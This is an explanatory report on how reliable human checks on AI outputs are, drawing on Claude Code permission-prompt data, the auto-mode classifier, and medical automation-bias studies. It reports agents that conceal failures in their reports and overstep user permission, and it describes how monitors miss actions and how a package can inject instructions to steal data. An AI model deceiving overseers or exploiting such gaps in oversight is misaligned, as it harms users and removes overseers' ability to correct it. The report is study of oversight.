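# Does Human Checking Make AI Outputs Safe?

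## What it means to rely on a human check

A human check is a step at which a person examines what an AI system has produced, or is about to do, and can stop it. Companies, lawmakers and AI developers routinely offer such checks, usually under the name "human in the loop", to address the worry that AI systems make harmful mistakes. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), which draws on policing, calls human review the most commonly proposed safety measure for AI in high-stakes settings, and the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of systems it classes as high-risk. Technology executives also publicly promise a human in the loop, but Axios (2025) pointed out in *"Humans in the loop" make AI work, for now* that they don't specify who these humans are or where in the process they come in.

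### Where a person can stand

Where human checkers sit in a process determines much of what they can catch. For example, an AI system might read claims for unemployment benefit, decide which ones are fraudulent, and make a finding of fraud against one claimant.

People may have influenced that finding while the system was being trained. Many developers train their systems with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In this method, people rate sample outputs, a second model called the reward model learns to predict their ratings, and the developers then adjust the main system towards outputs that the reward model scores highly. The raters never see the finding against this claimant, so their judgement affects it only through what the system learned from other examples.

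A caseworker might have to sign the finding before the agency sends it. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, call this position a gate, because the finding can't go out until the person acts. They call a supervisor who watches findings go out and can halt them a switch, because a finding goes out if the supervisor does nothing. An auditor who reads last month's findings is too late to spare those claimants the accusation, though the audit may lead the agency to fix the system. Even a weekly review is a check before the effect if the agency holds every finding until the review is over.

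The person checking also sees different information in each position. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) gives the example of a user who approves a high-level plan and so cannot catch an error in a low-level command. The problem is worst with agents, which are AI systems that take a series of actions with tools, such as running commands or using websites. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) accepts that people cannot approve every action in a long chain, and recommends combining approval at chosen points with monitoring, batch review and help from other AI systems. One such system is a classifier, a model that automatically sorts actions into those to allow and those to block. The person may see only the actions that the classifier passes on to them.

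### The case for a person

The case for human checking is strong, partly because people and AI models make different mistakes. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) tested AI models and 416 human raters on 3,957 questions relevant to AI oversight, such as whether an agent's plan is unsafe or whether a model is lying. Committees of three unaided raters got 62.5% right and the model Sonnet got 65.3%. But the committees were right on 12.7% of the questions where Sonnet was wrong, measured as a share of all questions, so always choosing the better of the two answers would have scored 78.0%. Human errors also overlapped less with a model's errors (a correlation of 0.41) than two different models' errors did with each other (0.60), which suggests that, on these questions at least, a person adds more to an AI's judgement than a second AI does.

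People also have information about the situation that the system lacks. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, imagine software that assumes blood transfusions are available when it estimates the risk of a treatment. A doctor who knows that the patient is a Jehovah's Witness can correct for that. A person whose approval is required can also refuse to give it. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) rates human authorisation as a highly reliable defence against catastrophic actions by agents, provided that the person can spot subtle changes in the agent's reasoning, though it reduces speed and scale.

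Michigan's unemployment agency offers a rough measure of how much human review helps. Its automated system flagged 53,633 cases as fraud between late 2013 and mid-2015, and when the state reviewed some of them, it found 93% were wrong, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). Crootof and colleagues report that the figure was 44% where a human reviewer had taken part. This was not a controlled comparison, and the cases that went to people may have differed from the others. Taken at face value, human review halved the error rate but still left nearly half of the accusations false.

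Finally, a human check gives others a person to hold responsible, which is a reason to want the check but not a reason to expect fewer harmful outputs. Crootof and colleagues list nine roles that a human in the loop may fill. Two of them, correcting errors and acting as a backstop when the system breaks down, bear directly on safety. Others include giving reasons that make a decision legitimate, respecting the dignity of the people it affects, answering for it afterwards, and preserving someone's job. A check can fill these other roles well even if it performs badly on safety. Someone with no power to change the outcome can still take the blame as a "liability sponge", and *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) warns against making people scapegoats for failures outside their control.

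Public trust is also a poor guide to safety. The In-Mind article *Human oversight of AI* finds strong evidence that having a human involved makes people more willing to accept AI, but only limited evidence that it lowers the risk. This report considers only safety, meaning how many harmful outputs take effect and what anyone can justifiably promise about that number.

### Lower risk is not a guarantee

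*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) measures the effectiveness of oversight by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. A check can be effective by this measure and still let harmful outputs through every week. A guarantee is a much stronger, justified claim that no harmful outputs will get through, including outputs unlike those used to test the check.

Some arithmetic shows the gap. Let N be the number of outputs, q the share that are harmful, and c the catch rate, meaning the share of harmful outputs that the check stops. The expected number of harmful outputs that pass is

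N × q × (1 − c)

Suppose an agency issues 10,000 decisions, one in a thousand is harmful, and its reviewers stop nine harmful decisions in ten. On average, one harmful decision will pass (10,000 × 0.001 × 0.1 = 1). Without the reviewers, ten would pass, so they are well worth having. But if the reviewers' misses are independent, the chance that at least one of the ten passes is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. To get that chance below 1%, the reviewers would have to catch about 99.9% of harmful decisions. If the agency handled a hundred times as many decisions at that catch rate, the chance would rise to about 63%.

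Stricter reviewing causes more false alarms. Of the 10,000 decisions, 9,990 are acceptable, and a false alarm rate of 1% stops about 100 of them, along with nine harmful ones. More than nine in ten stops are then mistakes, which gives the agency a reason to ask its reviewers to be less strict.

All of this treats c as known, but the people planning a deployment may only have assumed it. *READY or Not* (2026), a study of AI agents in companies, makes the assumption explicit and varies it. With the agents unchanged, lowering the assumed success rate of human review from 0.90 to 0.80 raised the average share of cases needing review by 23 percentage points. At 0.80, 311 of the 496 policies under study sent every case to a person, which amounts to not deploying the agent.

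### Average and worst case

A measured catch rate is an average over the errors used to measure it. It applies to new errors only if they resemble the old ones, and they no longer do once a process selects outputs for their ability to pass review. Suppose reviewers miss one harmful draft in ten, and a system generates 22 different harmful drafts. The chance that at least one would get past the reviewers is 1 − 0.9^22, or about 90%. If the system can predict which one and submits only that draft, the catch rate on what the reviewers receive drops from 90% to about 10%, even though the reviewers are working just as hard.

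Optimisation can exploit an evaluator's mistakes without anyone intending it. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, describes three ways this can happen: training, selection among finished outputs, and repeated revision of a system's instructions. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) measured the effect of selection using an automated check, a model that had learned to score candidate answers. As the number of candidates grew, the true quality of the top-scoring one improved up to about 512 candidates, then collapsed to 0.10 at 2,048, even as the check's score for it kept rising. When the check executed the candidates instead, quality improved steadily to 0.83. These figures come from a machine judge and don't give a precise estimate for people, but selection can exploit a person's blind spots in the same way if they stay the same from one attempt to the next.

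A guarantee has to cover the worst case, which is sometimes possible in mathematics. In an example from *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), a person has to verify the product of two matrices (grids of numbers) with at most a 5% risk of accepting a wrong one. Redoing the whole multiplication would expose any error, but the example assumes that the person does this correctly only 93.8% of the time, which leaves a risk of up to 6.2%. The person can instead use Freivalds' test, which multiplies the matrices by a random vector and compares the results. Any wrong product passes a round of this test with a probability of at most one half. Five rounds reduce the risk to at most 3.3%, including an allowance for human slips. This limit holds even if the error was chosen to avoid detection, because the random vector is picked afterwards. Nobody has a comparable test for a finding of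 fraud or a treatment plan.

### Six conditions for a reliable check

For most checks, then, reliability depends on the observer (the person carrying out the check) and on the surroundings. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, argue that effective oversight takes power over the system or its effects, sufficient knowledge of the situation, self-control, and the right intentions. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) starts from the failures instead: a workflow can include a person who sees too little, arrives too late, has no affordable way to check the work, or lacks the authority to stop it. Put together, and with one addition about how human and machine errors relate, these give six conditions:

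1. Every relevant output reaches the observer before it takes effect.
2. The observer sees the parts that matter.
3. The observer can tell a harmful output from an acceptable one.
4. The observer pays attention, and wants to find what is wrong.
5. The observer has the power to stop the output.
6. The observer's errors are independent of the AI's errors.

Leaving independence aside, a harmful output is stopped only if all five conditions hold for it. If each held for 98% of harmful outputs, independently of the rest, the catch rate would be 0.98^5, or about 90%. The arithmetic in the agency example therefore already assumed fairly good reviewers.

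General-purpose AI makes it especially hard for people to judge outputs. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* argues that with a narrow tool, a person only has to decide whether the output makes sense in a wider context. When the AI does the analysis itself, a proper check takes the same time and expertise that the AI was supposed to save.

Independence matters because a catch rate measures how often people catch the AI's errors, and people may do worse on the questions the AI gets wrong. In the study by Shi and colleagues, committees answered 62.5% of all questions correctly, but only 36.7% of those that Sonnet got wrong. If their errors had been independent of Sonnet's, they would have done equally well on both. With AI assistance, in which Sonnet offered up to three candidate answers with short reasons, overall accuracy barely changed (61.7%), but accuracy on the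 questions Sonnet got wrong fell to 20.6%. The comparison was observational, so the assistance may not explain the whole drop.

Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, also found that people's and language models' errors were positively correlated in forecasting and social science. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) found that people were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of items, and that combining the two judgements added just 0.4 percentage points to the AI's accuracy.

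Critics of human checks raise four main objections, which concern different conditions. One is that AI systems can deceive the observer, which interferes with seeing and judging. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research on agents whose reports conceal failures and whose stated reasoning does not match what drove their actions. Even an attentive expert who sees only the report may well approve it.

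The system can also bypass the observer. The output never reaches them, or reaches them when nobody can stop it, so their skill makes no difference. This can happen simply because the system is too fast, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes of chat applications with millions of users.

Developers can also have another AI do some or all of the observer's checking. A person then sees fewer outputs, and the check is less independent because different models make many of the same errors. The *Singapore Consensus* would let developers relax approval requirements for agents that have proved reliable. That may be sensible, but an agent with a good average record can still fail in a particular case.

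The last objection is that the check depends on training. When an agent has to decide for itself when to pause and ask, and what to report, its training determines which cases reach the observer and what the observer learns about them. Training can also undermine the check's independence. Mitchell and colleagues describe a possible feedback loop in which tired overseers approve fluent plans too quickly, developers count those approvals as successes, and the next version produces more of the plans that tired people approve.

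A human check can fail through inattention even when an honest system sends every action to a qualified person with full authority to refuse. After many routine requests, people stop reading what they approve (approval fatigue). They also tend to follow a machine's suggestion even when other evidence contradicts it (automation bias).

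## Permission prompts in Claude Code

Some of the best data on approval fatigue comes from Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic. A developer describes a task, and the agent reads files, edits code and runs commands on the developer's computer. Some commands can delete work or publish a password, so the agent originally stopped and asked before running them. In August 2026 Anthropic made an automated check the default for many users, citing an experiment in which the check caught 89% of dangerous commands and people caught 13.6%.

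### From prompts to a classifier

In Manual mode, the original setup, Claude Code asks for approval before it runs a command or modifies a file. The user can approve, refuse, or choose "Yes, and don't ask again", an option described in Anthropic's *Configure permissions*. Users can also write allow-rules, which approve every command of a given kind in advance, or switch to a mode that bypasses permission checks.

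Auto mode sends some actions to a classifier, itself a Claude model, instead of asking the user to approve them. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the classifier checks commands, web requests and changes outside the project. Claude can read and search files without a check because this can't change anything, and can edit files inside the project without one because the user can review and undo those edits later.

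The classifier works in two stages. A fast first stage makes a yes-or-no decision and leans towards blocking, and a second stage reasons through whatever the first one flagged. On 10,000 actions from Anthropic's own staff, adding the second stage cut the false alarm rate from 8.5% to 0.4%, but it also let more dangerous actions through. The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that they can't sway the classifier towards a bad decision.

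When the classifier blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to manual approval. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans start in auto mode from 14 August unless the user has chosen another default. In October, Anthropic announced the same default for most of its Claude apps.

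### What a 97% approval rate shows

Users approve 97% of permission prompts, and Anthropic takes this as a sign that many of them click without reading. The approval rate alone isn't enough to show this, because most commands are harmless. If one prompt in a thousand were dangerous, a perfect reviewer who refused only that one would approve 99.9%. Real users refuse about 30 in a thousand, so they must refuse at least 29 of those for other reasons, such as disliking the agent's approach. With a 97% approval rate, users could therefore be catching anywhere from 0% to 100% of dangerous commands.

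Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for whole tasks, compared with 3% of permission prompts. Users evidently read some of what the agent shows them. But people have preferences about plans that they don't have about a command to list files, so the gap between the two rates doesn't measure inattention to permission prompts.

The settings that users choose are better evidence. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks off, and in those sessions the human check has a catch rate of zero. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written an allow-rule for shell commands. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed any command outright and another 43% had rules for interpreters such as Python, which can run almost anything and so amount to nearly the same permission. (Auto mode sets such broad rules aside, since they would let commands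 skip the classifier.)

Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents for *From Delegation to Action Approval*, and 64% said they often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, the figure was still 61%. Developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem with agents were more likely to often approve without close review than those who hadn't (70% against 43%). *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver, and not necessarily trust.

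*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents harming users' files and found that weak user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those 105, the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files, so even an attentive user had little basis for judging it.

### One dangerous command per tester

To measure the catch rate directly, Anthropic needed commands it knew were dangerous. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a purpose-built test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt was changed to show a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the prompt's text changed, so approving it did no damage.

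The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), while the classifier blocked 937 of them (89%). Testers caught about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, but the classifier's rate stayed flat.

The decline is consistent with approval fatigue, but fatigue explains only a small part of the failure. If every tester had performed as well as the fresh ones, they would have caught about 179 commands instead of 143. Even the fresh testers missed 83% of the commands. They may already have had a habit of clicking through prompts, or the prompts may have contained too little information, and rest would not fix either problem.

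### How far the misses overlap

A company could keep both checks and stop a command if either the person or the classifier objects. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how many of the classifier's misses the person catches. Anthropic reports that testers refused six commands that the classifier allowed, while the classifier blocked 800 that testers approved.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
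|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Of 1,053 dangerous commands, the classifier alone missed 116 (11.0%). The classifier and the person together missed 110 (10.4%), so adding the person stopped six more.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, set out the general limits on shared errors for pairs of AI models, and the same arithmetic holds for a person and a classifier. If their miss rates are m1 and m2, then

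max(0, m1 + m2 − 1) ≤ joint miss rate ≤ min(m1, m2)

The share of commands that both checkers miss can't exceed the better checker's miss rate, because the better checker missed all of those commands. It has to be above zero only if the two miss rates add up to more than 100%, since some of the misses must then overlap. Here they add up to 97.4%, so the share could be zero. The testers' 143 refusals could in principle have included all 116 commands that the classifier let through.

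If the two checkers' misses were independent, the joint rate would be the product of the two, 86.4% × 11.0%, or 9.5%. The actual rate of 10.4% lies between that and the ceiling of 11.0%. The correlation between their misses, ρ, accounts for the difference:

joint miss rate = m1 × m2 + ρ × √(m1 × (1 − m1) × m2 × (1 − m2))

In this experiment the correlation ρ is only about 0.09, but with miss rates this far apart it can't exceed about 0.14, so the overlap is roughly three-fifths of the way from independence to the worst case. The testers caught 14.6% of the commands that the classifier also caught, but only 5.2% (6 of 116) of those it missed. If the errors were independent, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116. The exact size of the shortfall is uncertain because six is a small number, but its direction is consistent with the results of Shi and colleagues, whose human committees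 did worst on the questions that the AI got wrong.

A more careful person might add much more. Suppose a reviewer catches 80% of dangerous commands. The joint miss rate is 2.2% if the reviewer's misses are independent of the classifier's, but it stays at 11.0% if the reviewer misses everything the classifier misses. The joint rate therefore depends on how much their misses overlap, and a company that multiplies the two miss rates is assuming the more favourable case.

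### How far the result carries

The testers had little at stake because the project wasn't theirs. Developers working on their own projects might read more carefully, though the testers knew they were being watched, which probably made them more careful than usual. Anthropic reports no false alarm rate for either checker in this experiment, and it was assessing its own product. It also has a commercial interest in the answer, since it finds that business customers who adopt auto mode ship about 25% more code changes.

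The choice of commands matters more, because they were clearly dangerous and the experiment therefore tested whether a checker recognises danger in a line of text. Many real errors are instead about permission. Deleting a branch, for example, is fine if the user meant that branch. In March, Anthropic found that the classifier missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses that it examined, the classifier had correctly identified the danger but treated something the user had said as consent. For example, a user who asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) had not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

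An outside study, *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), tested auto mode on tasks that deliberately left the permitted targets unclear. Auto mode let through 81.0% of the actions that went too far. The paper stresses that its workload differs from Anthropic's, so this figure doesn't contradict the 17%. One reason for the misses is that edits inside the project skip the classifier, and these made up 36.8% of the actions that changed something. The classifier also missed 70.3% of the excessive actions that did reach it.

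*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou et al., 2026) tested a later version on the same tasks. Claude Code's classifier approved 13 of 24 actions that exceeded the user's permission and blocked 19 of 52 that stayed within it. Across the three products tested, 132 of 143 excessive actions broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read. For example, no checker had the information to enforce a rule that only the user's own files should be deleted. When the researchers added the missing rules to the request and reran the check, the miss rate of Claude Code's classifier fell from 67% to 8% and its false alarm rate from 42% to 2%.

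The user does know such things, and this is the main advantage that Anthropic's experiment couldn't measure. A tester who is working on someone else's project and reviewing a command that anyone should refuse has no private knowledge to contribute. On a real project, a user who reads the prompt might catch exactly the errors that the classifier is bound to miss.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Among those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. The sessions had real stakes, but a model graded the harm. Users also chose their own mode, so differences between the users or their tasks may explain some of the gap.

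Auto mode seems safer than permission prompts as most people use them, but Anthropic doesn't claim that it is safer than careful review. In March it called switching to auto mode "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action by hand, and in August it still advised users to personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure (the systems customers depend on).

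### Who checks the classifier

Once the classifier replaces the person, its mistakes become harder to see. The user may hear about a false alarm because it interrupts the agent, but learns that the classifier allowed a dangerous command only after the command has done damage.

Anthropic tests the classifier partly on 52 real examples from sessions in which an employee had refused an action or someone had flagged it afterwards. Auto mode is now the default inside the company too, so fewer employees are in a position to refuse actions, and this source of examples may shrink as the classifier takes on more responsibility.

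Outside testers can fill some of the gap. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked the classifier with synthetic examples of dangerous behaviour, and Anthropic strengthened it in response. The miss rate fell from 12% to 7% across the examples Apollo had shared and a second set it had withheld. Another firm, Trajectory Labs, tested prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file that the agent reads. None of its 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% of attempts succeeded when Anthropic's latest models ran with no additional safeguards, so most of the protection came from the models, and the test could show little about what the classifier adds.

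The software developer Simon Willison accepts that asking people to confirm every few steps doesn't produce safe behaviour. But in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), he points to the 11% of dangerous commands that got through and asks for more independent confirmation. He also describes an attack that he doubts any version of auto mode could stop. A software package includes instructions for the agent to download some files with a particular tool before running the package's tests. The tool secretly steals data, but the command looks like ordinary preparation.

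Adding a second AI checker may not help much. Gorbett and colleagues measured how often two models accept the same false claim. With one method of reading the models' internal states, pairing models from different families instead of the same one reduced the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but shared errors fell only from 9.8% to 8.9% of false claims. With another method, shared errors rose slightly. A stronger model isn't a sure remedy either. When Yang and colleagues replaced the classifier with a more capable Claude model, it missed one of the 24 excessive actions, but only because it refused to answer the second-stage questions and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block. On a separate set of 224 permitted actions, false alarms rose from 23 to 134.

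When the classifier blocks something, the agent may ask the user to approve it. This step can't catch anything that the classifier missed, and the user may approve something harmful that it caught. The testers approved 800 of the 937 commands that the classifier blocked. If they had made the final decision on those commands and decided the same way, the combined catch rate would have fallen from 89% to 13%. People would probably take more care over a rare request that follows a block. Anthropic designed the classifier never to approve sending code or secrets to an outside party, so the worst cases don't depend on that care. A user who wants to send them has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

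### Fewer and better prompts

Mitchell and colleagues argue that the design of agents causes much of this failure and that developers can change it. People using current agents have to check that a task is safe while trying to finish it, and they are shown technical detail faster than they can absorb it. Mitchell and colleagues recommend setting firm limits on what an agent may do alone, grouping related actions into one review, and requiring explicit verification before consequential steps. Organisations should schedule breaks and ensure that the person who approves an action is not the one who benefits from its approval. They can also plant known errors to test whether reviewers still catch them, as Anthropic did with its testers.

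Mitchell and colleagues accept that better tools alone won't be enough, partly because long use of automation can weaken the skills reviewers need. They also concede that users may dislike the extra effort and that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance. Their proposals draw on research into other kinds of automation, and they did not test them together on coding agents.

The simplest of these changes is to cut the number of prompts. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that an engineer at the autonomous driving company Nuro built a system to do this before auto mode existed. A small model approved routine actions, about 90% of the total, and sent anything sensitive to a person. He dropped the system when auto mode arrived.

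In the best available test, people who saw fewer permission prompts did not block more of an AI assistant's excessive actions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task. People who decided on every action blocked 59.6% of those seven. In a second group, a model approved eight routine actions and left the other ten, including all seven excessive ones, for people to decide. This group blocked 53.9% of the excessive actions.

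A third group wrote rules in advance to allow, forbid or ask about whole categories of action, such as spending money. They saw an average of 10.9 prompts instead of 18.0, but blocked only about 40% of the excessive actions. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved 66.8% of the excessive actions they were asked about, compared with 40.3% in the group that saw everything. Eighteen actions may be too few to cause the fatigue that fewer prompts should relieve. Some participants may also have welcomed the extra help, since large majorities in every group approved an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight. But the results provide no evidence that people who see fewer prompts examine each one more closely.

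More evidence supports providing better information. A command's text often doesn't reveal its effect. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) give the example of a routine instruction to clean up and rebuild a project. It deletes temporary files in one project but the source code in another, which has a different build file. Their system first runs each command in an isolated copy, then uses a model to check what the command did. When they hid harmful behaviour inside a tool, harm occurred in 7.8% of tasks with their system, compared with at least 35.3% with six existing systems. However, the evidence went to a model, so the result doesn't show how well people would use it.

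Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, did test people. In their main example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals, and the agent later asks to send the auditor a file called report.csv. The request looks fine unless the user knows that the agent built the file from the raw invoices. Eighty volunteers judged twelve requests each, using one of four displays:

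| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The exact action, the user's original limits and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, arranged to show the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

The catch rate rose from 45% to about 76%, but people took twice as long and raised a few more false alarms. Most of the gain came from supplying the facts. Arranging them around the consequence seemed to help further, but with 20 people per display, that difference could be due to chance.

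Half of the requests in this study were malicious, so participants had good reason to be suspicious. Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command among possibly more than fifty prompts, and the proportion is presumably even lower in ordinary work. Hossain and colleagues expect habit to become the main danger when violations are rare, and propose varying how often violations occur in future experiments. Planted errors might then help maintain reviewers' attention as well as measure it, because more frequent bad requests would give reviewers a reason to keep looking.

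## Doctors supervising a diagnostic AI that fails

In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested 48 doctors and final-year medical students with a diagnostic AI that got worse during the session. Participants' accuracy fell from 81% to 58%, and afterwards only six of them (12.5%) mentioned unprompted that the AI had become less reliable. Yet doctors ought to be better at checking an AI than people who approve commands for a coding agent, because they have trained for the task itself and can examine the evidence directly.

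### The heart-sound experiment

Each participant classified 40 recordings of heart sounds as normal or abnormal, with a picture of the sound and an AI recommendation to help. The researchers told them the AI had been 96% accurate in validation. In fact, the researchers had set its answers by hand so that it was right on nine of the first ten recordings, six of the next ten, five of the third ten, and none of the last ten. In the last ten, the picture and the sound also came from different recordings, which gave participants an extra clue that something was wrong.

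Half of the participants saw the AI's recommendation before they listened to the recording. The other half had to listen, classify the recording and rate their confidence first, and could change their answer after seeing the recommendation. The second procedure, called cognitive forcing, is meant to make people form their own view first, so that they treat the AI's answer as new evidence instead of starting from it and looking for reasons to agree.

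The AI was wrong on all of the last ten recordings, so participants' accuracy on these equals their catch rate, the share of wrong recommendations they rejected. This was 58%, when tossing a coin would have achieved 50%. The group that judged first did worse than the group that saw the AI's answer first (52% against 65%), the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. Scores varied so widely that a 95% confidence interval for this gap runs from about −2 to 27 percentage points. The experiment is therefore good evidence that judging first didn't help much, but weaker evidence that it does harm.

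Tiredness doesn't explain the decline, because participants who answered before seeing the AI's recommendation kept about the same unaided accuracy throughout. They gave up correct answers after seeing wrong recommendations, and their confidence in their unaided answers fell too. Across both groups, trust in the AI dropped only from 3.40 to 3.03 on a five-point scale. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that participants who kept disagreeing with a supposedly 96% accurate system questioned their own judgement instead of the AI's.

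A single doctor has little evidence that the AI is failing. Suppose the doctor, working alone, is right about 75% of recordings and makes errors unrelated to the AI's. The doctor would disagree with a 90% accurate AI on about 3 recordings in ten, rising to 4.5 if the AI's accuracy falls to 60%, 5 at 50%, and 7.5 at 0%. Until the AI fails completely, the increase is hard to distinguish from chance, and without knowing the right answers the doctor can't tell whose errors are causing it. Even when the researchers asked directly whether the system had changed, only 18 of the 48 participants (37.5%) said it had become less reliable.

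A hospital that pooled 1,000 such cases would see disagreements rise from about 300 to 450 as the AI's accuracy fell from 90% to 60%, a change far too large to be due to chance. Schlicker and colleagues therefore suggest that hospitals and developers, who can monitor many cases at once, should share responsibility for detecting malfunctions.

The experiment has several limits. Eighteen participants were students and only 11 were experienced doctors, although experience made no detectable difference to the results. A real system would rarely go from 90% accuracy to 0% within 40 cases, and a subtler or intermittent fault might be harder to notice. All participants went through the stages in the same order, and the last stage combined wrong answers with mismatched pictures, so the effects of the order, the wrong answers and the pictures can't be separated. Participants had no patient to examine,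 which may have made them worse at catching errors than they would be in a clinic, but they also worked in a quiet room without the time pressure and competing demands of a hospital.

### Two tests of success

Schlicker and colleagues propose two tests of whether human oversight succeeds: the person and the AI together should do better than the AI alone, or at least no worse than the person alone. In their results, whether oversight succeeded depended on which test was used and how well the AI was working.

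| AI's accuracy | Did people with the AI beat the AI alone? | Did they at least match people alone? |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | No (81%) | No shortfall reported |
| 60% | Yes | No |
| 50% | Yes | No |
| 0% | Yes (58%) | No |

When the AI was working well, participants did worse than if they had accepted every recommendation. Accuracy fell from 90% to 81%, so they must have rejected between about 10% and 21% of the correct recommendations, depending on how often they caught the one that was wrong. In a clinic, these false alarms would mean missed murmurs or unnecessary referrals.

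Once the AI began to fail, participants corrected some of its errors and so beat it. But an AI gets easier to beat as it gets worse, and even random guessing will beat one that is always wrong. Comparing participants with people working alone is more informative here, because it shows that participants would have done better without the AI. This comparison also has a weakness, because a doctor who ignores the AI completely will always do as well as one working alone.

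The right comparison depends on what the hospital would otherwise do. If it would let the AI decide alone, even a mediocre reviewer is valuable when the AI fails. If its doctors would otherwise work unaided, having a doctor supervise a failing AI is worse than having no AI. For the human check to be useful in both cases, the doctor and AI together must do at least as well as the better of the two would alone, and participants didn't manage this at any stage.

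Pairs of people and AI also tend to do worse than the better partner alone in other kinds of work. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) combined 1,955 results from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. But in the only 171 results that also allowed a comparison with the better partner alone, the combination did worse by 0.35 standard deviations. The same researchers' 2024 review found a similar pattern (0.64 better than people alone, 0.23 worse than the better partner) in almost entirely different studies, mostly of older AI. AI agents did the searching, reading and data extraction for the new analysis, and the researchers checked only small samples, but the agreement with the earlier, conventional review makes a serious error less likely.

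*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes a trial in which physicians who could use the AI model GPT-4 scored 76% on written diagnostic cases, compared with 74% for those who couldn't. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, so the physicians with access missed most of the improvement they could have gained from it.

According to *Confirmation bias* (2025), the 2024 review found losses mainly in decision tasks and gains in creating content. Where people were better than the AI, the combination usually beat both of them. The heart-sound participants were also better than the failing AI, but they did worse with it than unaided. One likely reason is that they didn't know they were now the better judge. People can weigh an AI's advice correctly only if they have some idea of how good it currently is, and a malfunction makes their earlier estimate wrong.

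### Automation bias

Automation bias can lead people to follow a wrong recommendation or to overlook a problem because the system didn't flag it. In both cases, they rely on the system's output instead of looking for evidence themselves.

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) demonstrated this bias in 27 radiologists. The radiologists rated 50 mammograms (breast X-rays) on BI-RADS, a standard scale for classifying findings, while a supposed AI suggested a category for each. The first ten suggestions were all right, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

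| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made almost no difference to the radiologists' accuracy when the AI was right. When it was wrong, the most experienced radiologists were more than twice as accurate as the least experienced, but even they misjudged over half of the scans. A hospital that monitored its staff only while the system worked would be unable to tell who was good at catching its errors. The radiologists never read the scans without the AI, so their accuracy may have fallen partly because the scans it got wrong were harder.

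In a study published in *Radiology* in July 2026, ten readers examined 60 cases without AI and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI tool, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. The median share of AI-missed cancers that readers found fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. Eye tracking showed that readers also looked at these cases slightly less intently when they used the tool.

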